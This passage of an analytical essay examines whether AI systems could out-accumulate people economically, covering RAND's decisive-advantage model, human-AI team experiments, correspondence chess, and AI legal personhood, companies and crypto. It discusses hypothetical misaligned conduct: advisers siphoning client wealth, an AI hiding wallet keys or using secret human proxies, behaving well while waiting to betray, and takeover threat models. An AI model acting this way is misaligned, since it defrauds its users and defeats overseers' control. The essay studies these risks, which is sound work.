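*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI and distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the leader's research speeds up and it makes progress in four months that would take the follower 40, the calendar lag is four months, but the catch-up time is 40 months unless the follower can copy some of the work. Faster research helps keep the leader ahead, and how fast its advances spread to the follower determines how quickly the follower can catch up.

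Copying a technology often takes know-how as well as information. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes how Americans in the late eighteenth century tried and failed to reproduce Britain's water-powered cotton mills from hearsay. Then Samuel Slater, who had experience with the British technology, came to the United States and within a year developed the country's first viable cotton-spinning mill. His know-how gave New England an advantage over places that lacked it, but such an advantage can end when later machines take less skill to build and run.

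### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A lead grows when the forces that widen it are stronger than diffusion, and shrinks otherwise. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models these opposing forces. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

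The model has a leader and a follower, each of which is a country or a bloc of countries. Four gaps separate them: how capable their AI is, how widely they use it, how much computing hardware they have, and how much other capital they have. Sytsma measures these gaps as logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means the two are equal. When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, two equations decide the outcome:

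change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. λx and λz are negative when the gaps tend to close by themselves, because the follower imitates the leader or the leader runs out of new places to use AI. A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it. λx is positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that a technology gap widens by itself, which Sytsma describes as an intelligence explosion.

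Even if both gaps tend to close by themselves, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz.

The left side measures the strength of the loop from use to better technology and back to more use, and the right side measures the combined strength of the forces that close the gap. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though the technology spreads quickly. In another example, where AI progress has stalled, the left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

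Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use AI more widely, learn more and earn more. The condition for a growing lead then becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware and λh is how fast a hardware lead fades. With β at 0.9, μ at 0.1 and both λx and λh at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead therefore grows, even though the leader's technology and hardware advantages would each erode on their own.

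### How often does the leader pull away?

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. In about 51 percent of them, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In 21 percent, the two tended back towards equality. In the other 28 percent, the two were technically diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

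A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When capital adjusted quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start and in 62 percent of those with a 24-month head start. But the share of simulations that tended back towards equality stayed near 20 percent, because a head start changes the size of a lead without changing the forces that widen or narrow it.

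Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it mainly through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it mainly through the loop between use and better technology, partly because a leader that expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware.

The headline figure mostly reflects how often Sytsma assumed an intelligence explosion, so these percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of the simulations, or roughly 2,500, a self-widening technology gap from the start. Nearly 80 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. Without an intelligence explosion, a lead can grow for decades, but it rarely becomes overwhelming within 20 years.

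### Acting early or acting forcefully

Sytsma then took the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, reran them from the moment when the leader was five times richer, and let the follower respond. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware and supply chains. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

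| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped most when there was an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of hundredfold gaps if it began early, compared with 12 percent if it began when the gap was already fivefold. Even early denial usually failed because it slowed the leader without removing the feedback that was widening the gap.

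In a shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. His results without an intelligence explosion support this less well. Strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and when started at a fivefold gap, it prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial. A late response to slow accumulation can therefore still work if it is forceful enough.

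The follower has some time in either case. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although a few leaders reached it in three. But the follower would have to work out which process was under way before it could choose a response.

### Why accelerating growth would favour people at first

If larger parties grow faster, an early lead tends to last, and people start with the lead. The small starting share of AI systems could then be a serious obstacle. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate is k times size, so AI systems that began with an economy a hundredth the size of the human one would need a k more than a hundred times as large to overtake people. With the milder acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu's figures suggest, the same AI systems would have to be about four times better than people at turning a given amount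 of resources into growth. If growth did not depend on size, any lasting advantage would be enough, and the starting share would matter little.

This obstacle applies only to AI systems that cut themselves off. AI systems that traded with people would share in the growth of the same large economy. They could then accumulate wealth faster than people by earning more or spending less. By Davidson's reasoning, they would have no reason to leave that economy until they held more than half of what they needed to keep growing. After that, they would have the advantage of size, and people who refused to trade with them would fall behind.

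### What a bloc of AI systems would be

Sytsma's blocs are economies with their own populations, and he assumes that AI does what its operators intend. The gap he measures is therefore between two groups of people, and his percentages don't indicate how often AI systems would get ahead of humanity.

A bloc of AI systems would start without territory and would consist of whatever companies, computers, robots and money served the AI systems' own goals, wherever they were. A data centre whose AI worked faithfully for its owners would belong to the human bloc, even if a copy of the same model nearby pursued its own goals. Whether many AI systems would act as one side is a separate question.

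This makes it harder to say whether humans or AI systems would benefit from the feedback loops in Sytsma's model. When a company uses AI widely, the company and the AI's developer learn from it and collect the income. An AI system working for itself would gain from the loop only if it could keep the income and decide how to reinvest it.

Much of the human bloc's workforce would be AI, a weakness that neither of Sytsma's blocs has. If people stopped dealing with AI systems they distrusted, they would keep their land and factories but might lose the labour that made growth accelerate. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, an earlier RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), gives an idea of how much growth they could lose. It projected that by 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce would be growing at least 25 percentage points faster than economies that kept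 AI as a tool.

### Would trade spread the gains?

Trade would give people a share of the gains as long as AI systems needed things that people owned. In the German factory example, Davidson argues that competition between AI suppliers might leave most of the profit with the factories' owners, while a single supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. The same would be true if AI systems sold their own work.

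People's bargaining power would weaken once AI systems had enough factories and robots of their own. Davidson's calculation for a single AI company suggests how long that might take. He generously assumes the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up. But unless physical capital could double within weeks, AI systems would depend on human-owned factories for years.

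### Can people copy what they don't understand?

Countries catch up with each other mainly through diffusion, which works only if the follower can use what it copies. The Americans who tried and failed to copy British cotton mills from hearsay were as intelligent as the British and lacked only experience. People trying to copy a superhuman AI system's inventions might lack the necessary intelligence as well.

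An AI model is easier to copy than a cotton mill, because people can run a copy without understanding how it works. But the copy would be another AI system, so it would help people keep up only if it acted on their behalf.

Copying may not be enough for people to catch up with inventions made by AI. Suppose AI systems double the performance of a product every month, and human engineers need six months to take one apart and reproduce it. By the time they had a working copy, the newest version would be 64 times better. Engineers with similarly capable AI could copy faster, since the abilities that speed up invention also speed up imitation. People's chance of catching up would therefore depend on having capable AI that they could trust to explain the leader's work and help them reproduce it.

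### Could people act in time?

The followers Sytsma describes respond only after the leader is ahead, and they have to apply pressure from outside. People could act against AI systems earlier, while those systems held a tiny share of the world's wealth, and could do so from inside, because people own the hardware and write the laws.

It might be harder for people to notice AI systems pulling ahead than for a country to notice a rival doing so. Governments publish national income figures, but nobody publishes the income of AI systems, and wealth that served an AI system's goals might be registered in the name of a person or an ordinary company. People would also have less reason to act than a rival country would, since many of them would be getting richer from the same growth.

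## Would people using AI tools keep pace with AI agents?

People who wanted to keep up with AI agents could use AI themselves. Grace argues that the standard for "human-level" rises as better tools make people more capable. She writes that an AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She is thinking mainly of tool AI, which does cognitive work on request and leaves the choice of goals and plans to a person. AI Impacts later widened the comparison to people using the best AI of any kind, including agents.

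Grace argues that a smaller gap in ability between people with tools and AI agents would make any loss of control slower and easier to offset by other means, such as subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage. She does not claim that people with tools would beat agents.

### The hired adviser

AI systems that began with 1 percent of all wealth and earned 5 percentage points a year more than people would match them after about 92 years, if both reinvested everything and returns compounded continuously. But if people can hire an equally good AI to manage their money, they earn the same return minus the cost of the service. If the computing for that service costs people 1 percent of their wealth each year, the AI systems would need about 460 years to catch up. If AI investors have to pay just as much for their own computing, both sides earn the same net return.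 In Blume and Easley's model of markets, the two sides would have equally accurate beliefs and differ only in patience.

Christiano makes a similar argument about influence in general. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal shares, so people should expect to keep 99 percent. This requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of people can copy any strategy an equally well-resourced AI could use to gain lasting influence. For example, if an AI would get ahead by buying chip factories, people could have their own AI do the same for them.

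Some strategies are impossible to copy. Christiano imagines a party with 1 percent of the resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority has no matching threat. An AI could also threaten to release a plague that would kill people and leave machines unharmed. Christiano concludes that the assumption that any strategy can be copied isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He also notes that a majority can often just stop a minority instead of copying it.

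Hiring an adviser also doesn't make people save more. Christiano says that if an AI devoted everything it had to the long run and people devoted only a tenth, the AI might end up with 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. He treats this as a one-time loss, which is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow. But if they spend half their returns every year, they keep falling further behind the AI.

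The advisers also have to be equally good. People with worse advisers would lose ground to people with better ones, as the employees represented by the weaker model did in Project Deal.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments on teams of people and AI give some idea of whether people using AI can match AI alone. The most informative ones test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

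*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined 106 experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). One of the researchers told MIT Sloan, their business school, that many people would have expected the combination to do much better.

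The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

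This is a problem for Grace's objection, because the gradual route concerns AI systems that are much better than people. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models.

The pattern has so far held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone. But the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

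*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) found the same pattern in medicine. In all six clinical settings it reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo add that an organisation using a human and AI team normally can't see this, because it knows how the team did but not how the person or the AI would have done alone on the same cases, unless it pays for some of them to be repeated. A company could therefore keep a human reviewer who makes its results worse, or remove one who makes them better, without finding out.

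### Where people still add something

A person working with an AI sometimes does better than either would alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested 667 people on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5 percent right, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39 percent for Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by about 16, even though Llama alone scored lower than people did.

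People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Those who were good at inferring what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better than others at solving problems without it.

Being able to converse with the AI seems to matter. In a second dataset, 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation but couldn't ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who got none. But both models in the conversation study are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so that study doesn't show that people could still improve on a much stronger model.

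Studies of business decisions have had mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who had a language model's advice on how much stock to order scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the model alone and people without the model. All three groups also had recommendations from a standard ordering formula. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions of which new ventures would succeed. Combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone. This test only merged separate predictions, so an expert who could question the model might have added more.

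The venture test is more relevant to the hired-adviser argument than the inventory test, which is closer to running a shop, because investors earn their returns by choosing investments. Together, the tests suggest that people add the most when they can discuss the problem with the AI or know something it doesn't.

Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. Their 2024 review found losses on tasks that required choosing between fixed options, and signs of a gain on open-ended work such as writing or making images. They suggest that a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. A study cited in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) found that people and AI assessing medical reviews together reached 89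 to 96 percent accuracy, better than either alone.

In most of the team experiments, people make the final decision. Someone with a better adviser could instead do what it recommends and get the adviser's results. Poor team results therefore don't refute the hired-adviser argument, but they do suggest that as AI systems improve, people will have to choose between checking every decision, which lowers returns, and letting the adviser decide.

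### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people competing with computer help. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced matches between computer-assisted players in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov, in a passage reprinted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, credits the amateurs' skill at directing their computers and concludes that weak players with a good process had beaten strong players with a worse one. In a similar tournament in 2017, a computer program came first, and the best team that included a person came third.

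In the world correspondence chess championship, players have days to think about each move and may use computers. In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were drawn, according to Slashdot. Jon Edwards won the title with only two wins, and he says one of them was due to a clerical error. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, all because a player died, and ten people shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). By August 2026, 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

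In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says that his best ideas were "computer checked but human inspired". He thinks computers are still weak at very long plans when the pawns are locked. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes how little players can now gain from this weakness. In one game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn one step further. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, and the game ended in a draw.

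The draws partly support the hired-adviser argument, because differences in human skill almost stop affecting the result when everyone has a very strong adviser. A person who adds nothing can still draw, and a draw would be enough to keep one's share in the gradual route. But chess may leave no room for a better player to win once both sides make almost no mistakes. Investment and invention have no known limit of this kind, so a small difference between advisers could keep producing gains.

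Correspondence chess is also very slow. The 33rd final took almost three years. A commenter on *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* points out that people may still improve a computer's play, but only by spending a lot of time on it. Few businesses could wait that long for people to improve an AI's work.

### What agents can do that tools can't

Grace allows that agents could have three advantages over a person with tool AI. One is that an equally capable tool may not exist, because training a sufficiently capable system might always produce something with goals of its own.

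Another advantage of an agent is that it knows the final goal at every step, while a tool doing one part of the job does not. Suppose a person planning a factory asks one tool for a cheap site and another for a design that is quick to build. Each might give a good answer, but the design might not fit the site. An agent planning the whole factory would consider both from the start. The person can fix the mismatch by explaining more to each tool, but that takes time.

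The third is that using a mental ability is easier than using a tool. Grace compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. Mental arithmetic helps someone buy cheaper groceries, because people don't take out a calculator for every item, but it helps little in choosing a mortgage, when a calculator is worth the few seconds it takes. She concludes that agents might have a large advantage in fast-changing situations and only a small one in big, occasional tasks such as advanced science.

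Her conclusion is weaker if small decisions add up. Someone who takes five minutes to check a decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, checking them all would take more than a hundred people. The owner could check only the largest decisions. This works if a few decisions account for most of the money, but it would miss losses spread over thousands of small ones.

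In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems make most trades, run most investment firms and write most code. People in these areas rely on AI to understand what is going on, so even a person who checks a decision uses information from an AI.

### Trust as a handicap

AI agents have their own disadvantage, because people have reason not to trust them. Grace describes two problems. The first is that an agent whose aims differ slightly from its user's does slightly worse work. The second is that even if the agent's aims are exactly right, a user who can't verify this has to allow for the chance that they aren't. People might therefore choose a somewhat worse option that they know to be reliable.

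How much better the agent must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a reliable worker does a job worth 1 unit. An agent does it better, for a value of 1 + a, but with probability p it betrays its user, who then gets nothing and loses a further L units. On average, the agent is the better choice only if

a > p(1 + L) / (1 − p).

If the user puts the chance of betrayal at 1 percent, and the further loss from a betrayal would equal the value of the job, the agent needs to be only about 2 percent better than a person using AI tools. It must be 11 percent better if the further loss would be ten times the value of the job, and about twice as good if it would be a hundred times. Distrust would therefore keep agents out of power stations, where a betrayal could do more damage, for much longer than out of shops.

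This protection is weaker if the company wouldn't bear the whole loss from a betrayal. If a betrayal would cost society a hundred times the job's value but cost the company only ten times that value, the company would switch to the agent at an 11 percent advantage. The protection also weakens over time, because people lower their estimate of the risk after years of good service, and a disloyal system could behave well for years while waiting for a better opportunity.

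Adoption so far roughly fits this picture. In Project Deal, people let Claude trade for them unsupervised, but only in cheap goods. In the clinical settings Khosravi and Huo describe, clinicians remain responsible for the final decision, although the AI alone did better. Khosravi and Huo also cite Anthropic's report that its employees use Claude often but can fully delegate only 0 to 20 percent of their work.

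These examples don't isolate the effect of distrust. Medical law and liability would keep clinicians in charge even if they trusted the AI completely. Anthropic's employees may supervise Claude because it still makes mistakes, which would fit Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met its standard for staff. If people supervise AI systems mainly because the systems lack ability, supervision could decline quickly as they improve.

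### If the adviser is disloyal

Distrust slows AI agents, but it also makes it harder for people to keep pace by hiring agents themselves. If people can't tell whether an agent is loyal, they have the same reason to avoid taking its advice as they do to avoid employing it. Tool AI needs less trust because the person still chooses the plan, but it lacks some of an agent's advantages.

Christiano lists misalignment first among eleven ways his assumption could fail, and considers it the most important. If every very capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. Everyone else could hire as many AI advisers as they liked, but none would be working toward their goals.

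A less extreme case is an adviser that does its job but takes a little for itself. Economists use "agency rents" to mean what agents gain because their interests differ from their employer's and the employer can't watch everything. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?* explains that in Christiano's picture, such rents could build up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people, even if people were richer than before.

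Even small rents could shift much of people's wealth to AI systems. Suppose people and AI systems earn the same return and reinvest all of it, but advisers divert 1 percent of human wealth each year to funds that AI systems control. If AI systems began with 1 percent of all wealth, they would have half after about 68 years. That is faster than if they openly earned returns 5 percentage points higher than people's, because people start with 99 times as much wealth to take from. If advisers diverted only 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 680 years, so monitoring that caught most of the theft would still help a great deal.

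A loyal AI adviser may not be enough if it does only what the user understands and approves. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, objects that people make many mistakes about how to achieve their long-term goals. An adviser that deferred to those mistakes would do much worse than one that correctly understood the user's goals and planned for them with superhuman skill, especially if misaligned AI systems could exploit the mistakes. Christiano replies that the user can give a broader instruction, such as to make money and keep the user in control of it. The adviser could then use strategies the user would never have thought of, but the user would be less able to tell whether it was following the instruction.

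## Can AI systems hold property and money of their own?

Grace doubts that AI systems would accumulate anything. People need wages as a reason to work, but an AI system does what it was trained to do, so she sees no need to pay it. People would probably own the systems and receive the proceeds from selling the systems' work. An AI system that diverted some of that money would need somewhere to keep it.

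This objection matters because an AI system that kept nothing for itself would never catch up with human wealth, however well it invested for someone else. But it could start with a tiny amount. If it kept $1,000 and its wealth grew 20 percentage points a year faster than people's, it would match $400 trillion of human wealth in about 134 years.

Grace's objection mainly concerns systems around human level or somewhat above it. She allows that more powerful systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changed. Her point about wages also assumes that training works well enough for a system to do its job without a reward. A system with its own goals might work badly, or partly for its own benefit, unless somebody gave it a reason not to.

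### Legal persons

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property, make contracts and go to court. Human beings are natural persons. Companies and charities are juristic persons, which have some of the same rights because that makes it easier for people to do business with them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) notes that the idea of juristic persons is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, who explained in 1250 how a monastery could have rights even though it had no soul.

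An AI system is neither a natural person nor a legal person under American law. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), courts have not settled whether it is a product, a service or something else, but it has no rights or duties of its own. If an AI agent orders a laptop, the laptop belongs to whoever the agent was acting for.

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's legislators were mainly concerned about rights for animals and the environment, and AI was a minor concern. Tennessee's bill was about AI itself. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, and the same site's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it.

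In all, legislators in 12 states have introduced similar bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It did not become law, but its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Kentucky state representative is proposing a law under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

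These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person in some future case. The laws also leave open whether an AI system can run a company, which is already a legal person.

Some of the bills would close that gap. Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and from holding title to land, intellectual property or digital assets, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026). Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Neither bill was law by September 2026.

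The European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Argentina's government has gone further by planning for companies that need no human shareholders.

### Companies with no human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in the 2010s that existing law already lets AI systems use a company's rights. In his method, someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to doing whatever a particular AI system decides. That person gives the company some money and then resigns as its only member, or owner. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but it has no human owner and the AI system makes its decisions. Another law professor, L. M. LoPucki, wrote that anyone could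 give an algorithm legal personhood "merely by putting it in control" of an LLC, according to Mind Matters' *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* (2019).

Under the model statute that many American states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. A judge might disagree, on the ground that legislators never meant to create companies that belong to nobody. In practice, somebody also has to handle the company's taxes and official filings, and banks commonly ask for the name of a human who controls it. Legislators could also settle the question by adding one sentence that requires every LLC to have a member.

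If the method worked, nobody would have an owner's right to take the money back. Creditors could still sue, and the state could dissolve the company, but both would need a legal reason.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, is considering a legal entity for AI agents that would still have a human owner. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Neither is neutral, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. They think a ban would fail and would drive AI-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give these businesses a legal form that provides injured parties with someone to sue and money set aside to pay them.

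Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which could sue, be sued and hold property. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business, but not another AIC. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, and the operating agreement could not override this, so Bayern's method would not work.

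The member could take the money back at almost any time. Suppose an AIC had $500,000 and owed $200,000. The member could dissolve it, pay the debts and keep $300,000, and the AI manager would get nothing. The manager could not sue on the company's behalf to stop this, because only the member could do so. The member could also change the manager's training, and would have to be able to shut it down.

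The draft may leave a gap, because a member could itself be a company and the definition of a member does not require a human owner further up the chain of ownership. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would vet every applicant during the 30-month trial, so it could refuse such an arrangement.

Delaware's proposal to let AI run companies was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee wrote to the state's governor to ask for documents about it (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*).

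Hoel and Aguirre object that an AIC would in practice give its AI manager the rights of a corporation. That fairly describes the manager's day-to-day powers, but it leaves out the member's right to close the company and keep what is left. The objection is stronger against Argentina's plan. President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a legal category for businesses run by AI agents or robots, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These companies could hold assets and sign contracts, and they would not need human shareholders.

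Even so, Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the most autonomous kind of company would need two people. One would sign whatever legally needs a human signature. The other, the promoter, would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. These people could obstruct the company or end up paying its debts, but neither role would make them owners of its profits. If the company had no shareholders, it could keep the profits and use them to grow. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to giving AI systems the starting stake that Grace expects them to lack.

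The bill may still change substantially. After criticism, the government decided in August to revise the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that in September, Milei was still promising limited liability for AI companies when he spoke at the United Nations and to business audiences in New York.

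### Spending money that belongs to someone else

An AI system can decide where money goes without having its own company. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *Fortune*. Muse, a rival agent from Meta, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October, according to the news outlet CNA. If each of those users let Muse spend $100, it would handle more than $1 billion.

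None of that money would belong to Muse or to Dots. A user who grew suspicious could disconnect the account, and a bank or card company could often reverse a payment. But the user would first have to notice something wrong, and might miss an agent regularly choosing a slightly worse deal.

Cryptocurrency is harder to take back because anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and no bank can undo the payment. An AI system that created a key and hid a copy could spend the coins even though it would have no legal title to them. Its owner could search the hardware for the key or switch the system off, but switching it off might leave the coins lost to everybody. The coins would also be less useful to the system if it had to exchange them for ordinary money, because exchanges can freeze accounts and courts can order them to.

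Manfred, an AI agent from a company called ClawBank, has an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to Tradebytes (2026). ClawBank believes Manfred is the first AI agent to have formed its own corporation without help, and Claw Times reports that Manfred owns the new company, an LLC. These claims come largely from ClawBank, and the last one is doubtful because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot own an LLC. Either some person or business owns Manfred's company, or the company has no member and depends on Bayern's disputed argument. ClawBank could also presumably reprogram Manfred or turn it off.

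An earlier case involved much more money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Admirers then sent it tokens of a cryptocurrency it had promoted, and its holdings rose above $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the chatbot could not have stopped him from taking the money.

An AI system could also ask people to hold property for it. Most people who take instructions from an AI system today are employed by someone else, as the staff of the San Francisco shop are by Andon Labs. A person who secretly held money for an AI system would legally own the money and could keep it. The system could not sue, because it is not a legal person, and it might avoid drawing attention to the arrangement anyway. It could reduce the risk by leaving each helper only a little money at a time and paying well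 for continued service, much as criminals do with people they cannot take to court.

Finally, an AI system might gain influence without handling any money. Grace imagines one that writes advertisements. Nobody pays it, but it gains something if it can write copy that does the job and also slightly furthers its own goals. The owner would have nothing to take back. They could withdraw the advertisement or replace the system, but could not undo the advertisement's effect on people who had already read it.

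But unlike money in an account, which can earn a return, this kind of influence is hard to save up, because readers forget advertisements. For the influence to compound, the system would have to change something lasting, such as which AI system a company buys next or what goes into the next system's training.

### The case for giving AI systems property

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems had rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. In their view, an AI system with its own goals and no rights has little to lose by resisting, since people can switch it off or retrain it at any time. If it might resist, people have a reason to act first, which gives it a reason to act before they do. Both sides could end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

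A simple example shows how trade could help. Suppose a year of peaceful trade is worth 3 to each side and a year of conflict is worth 1. A side that attacks by surprise gets 5 that year, and its victim gets nothing. If there were only one year, attacking would be better whatever the other side did. But if trade would otherwise continue, and an attack would lead to permanent conflict, the attacker gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 every year after. Peace is then better for any side that values each year more than half as much as the year before.

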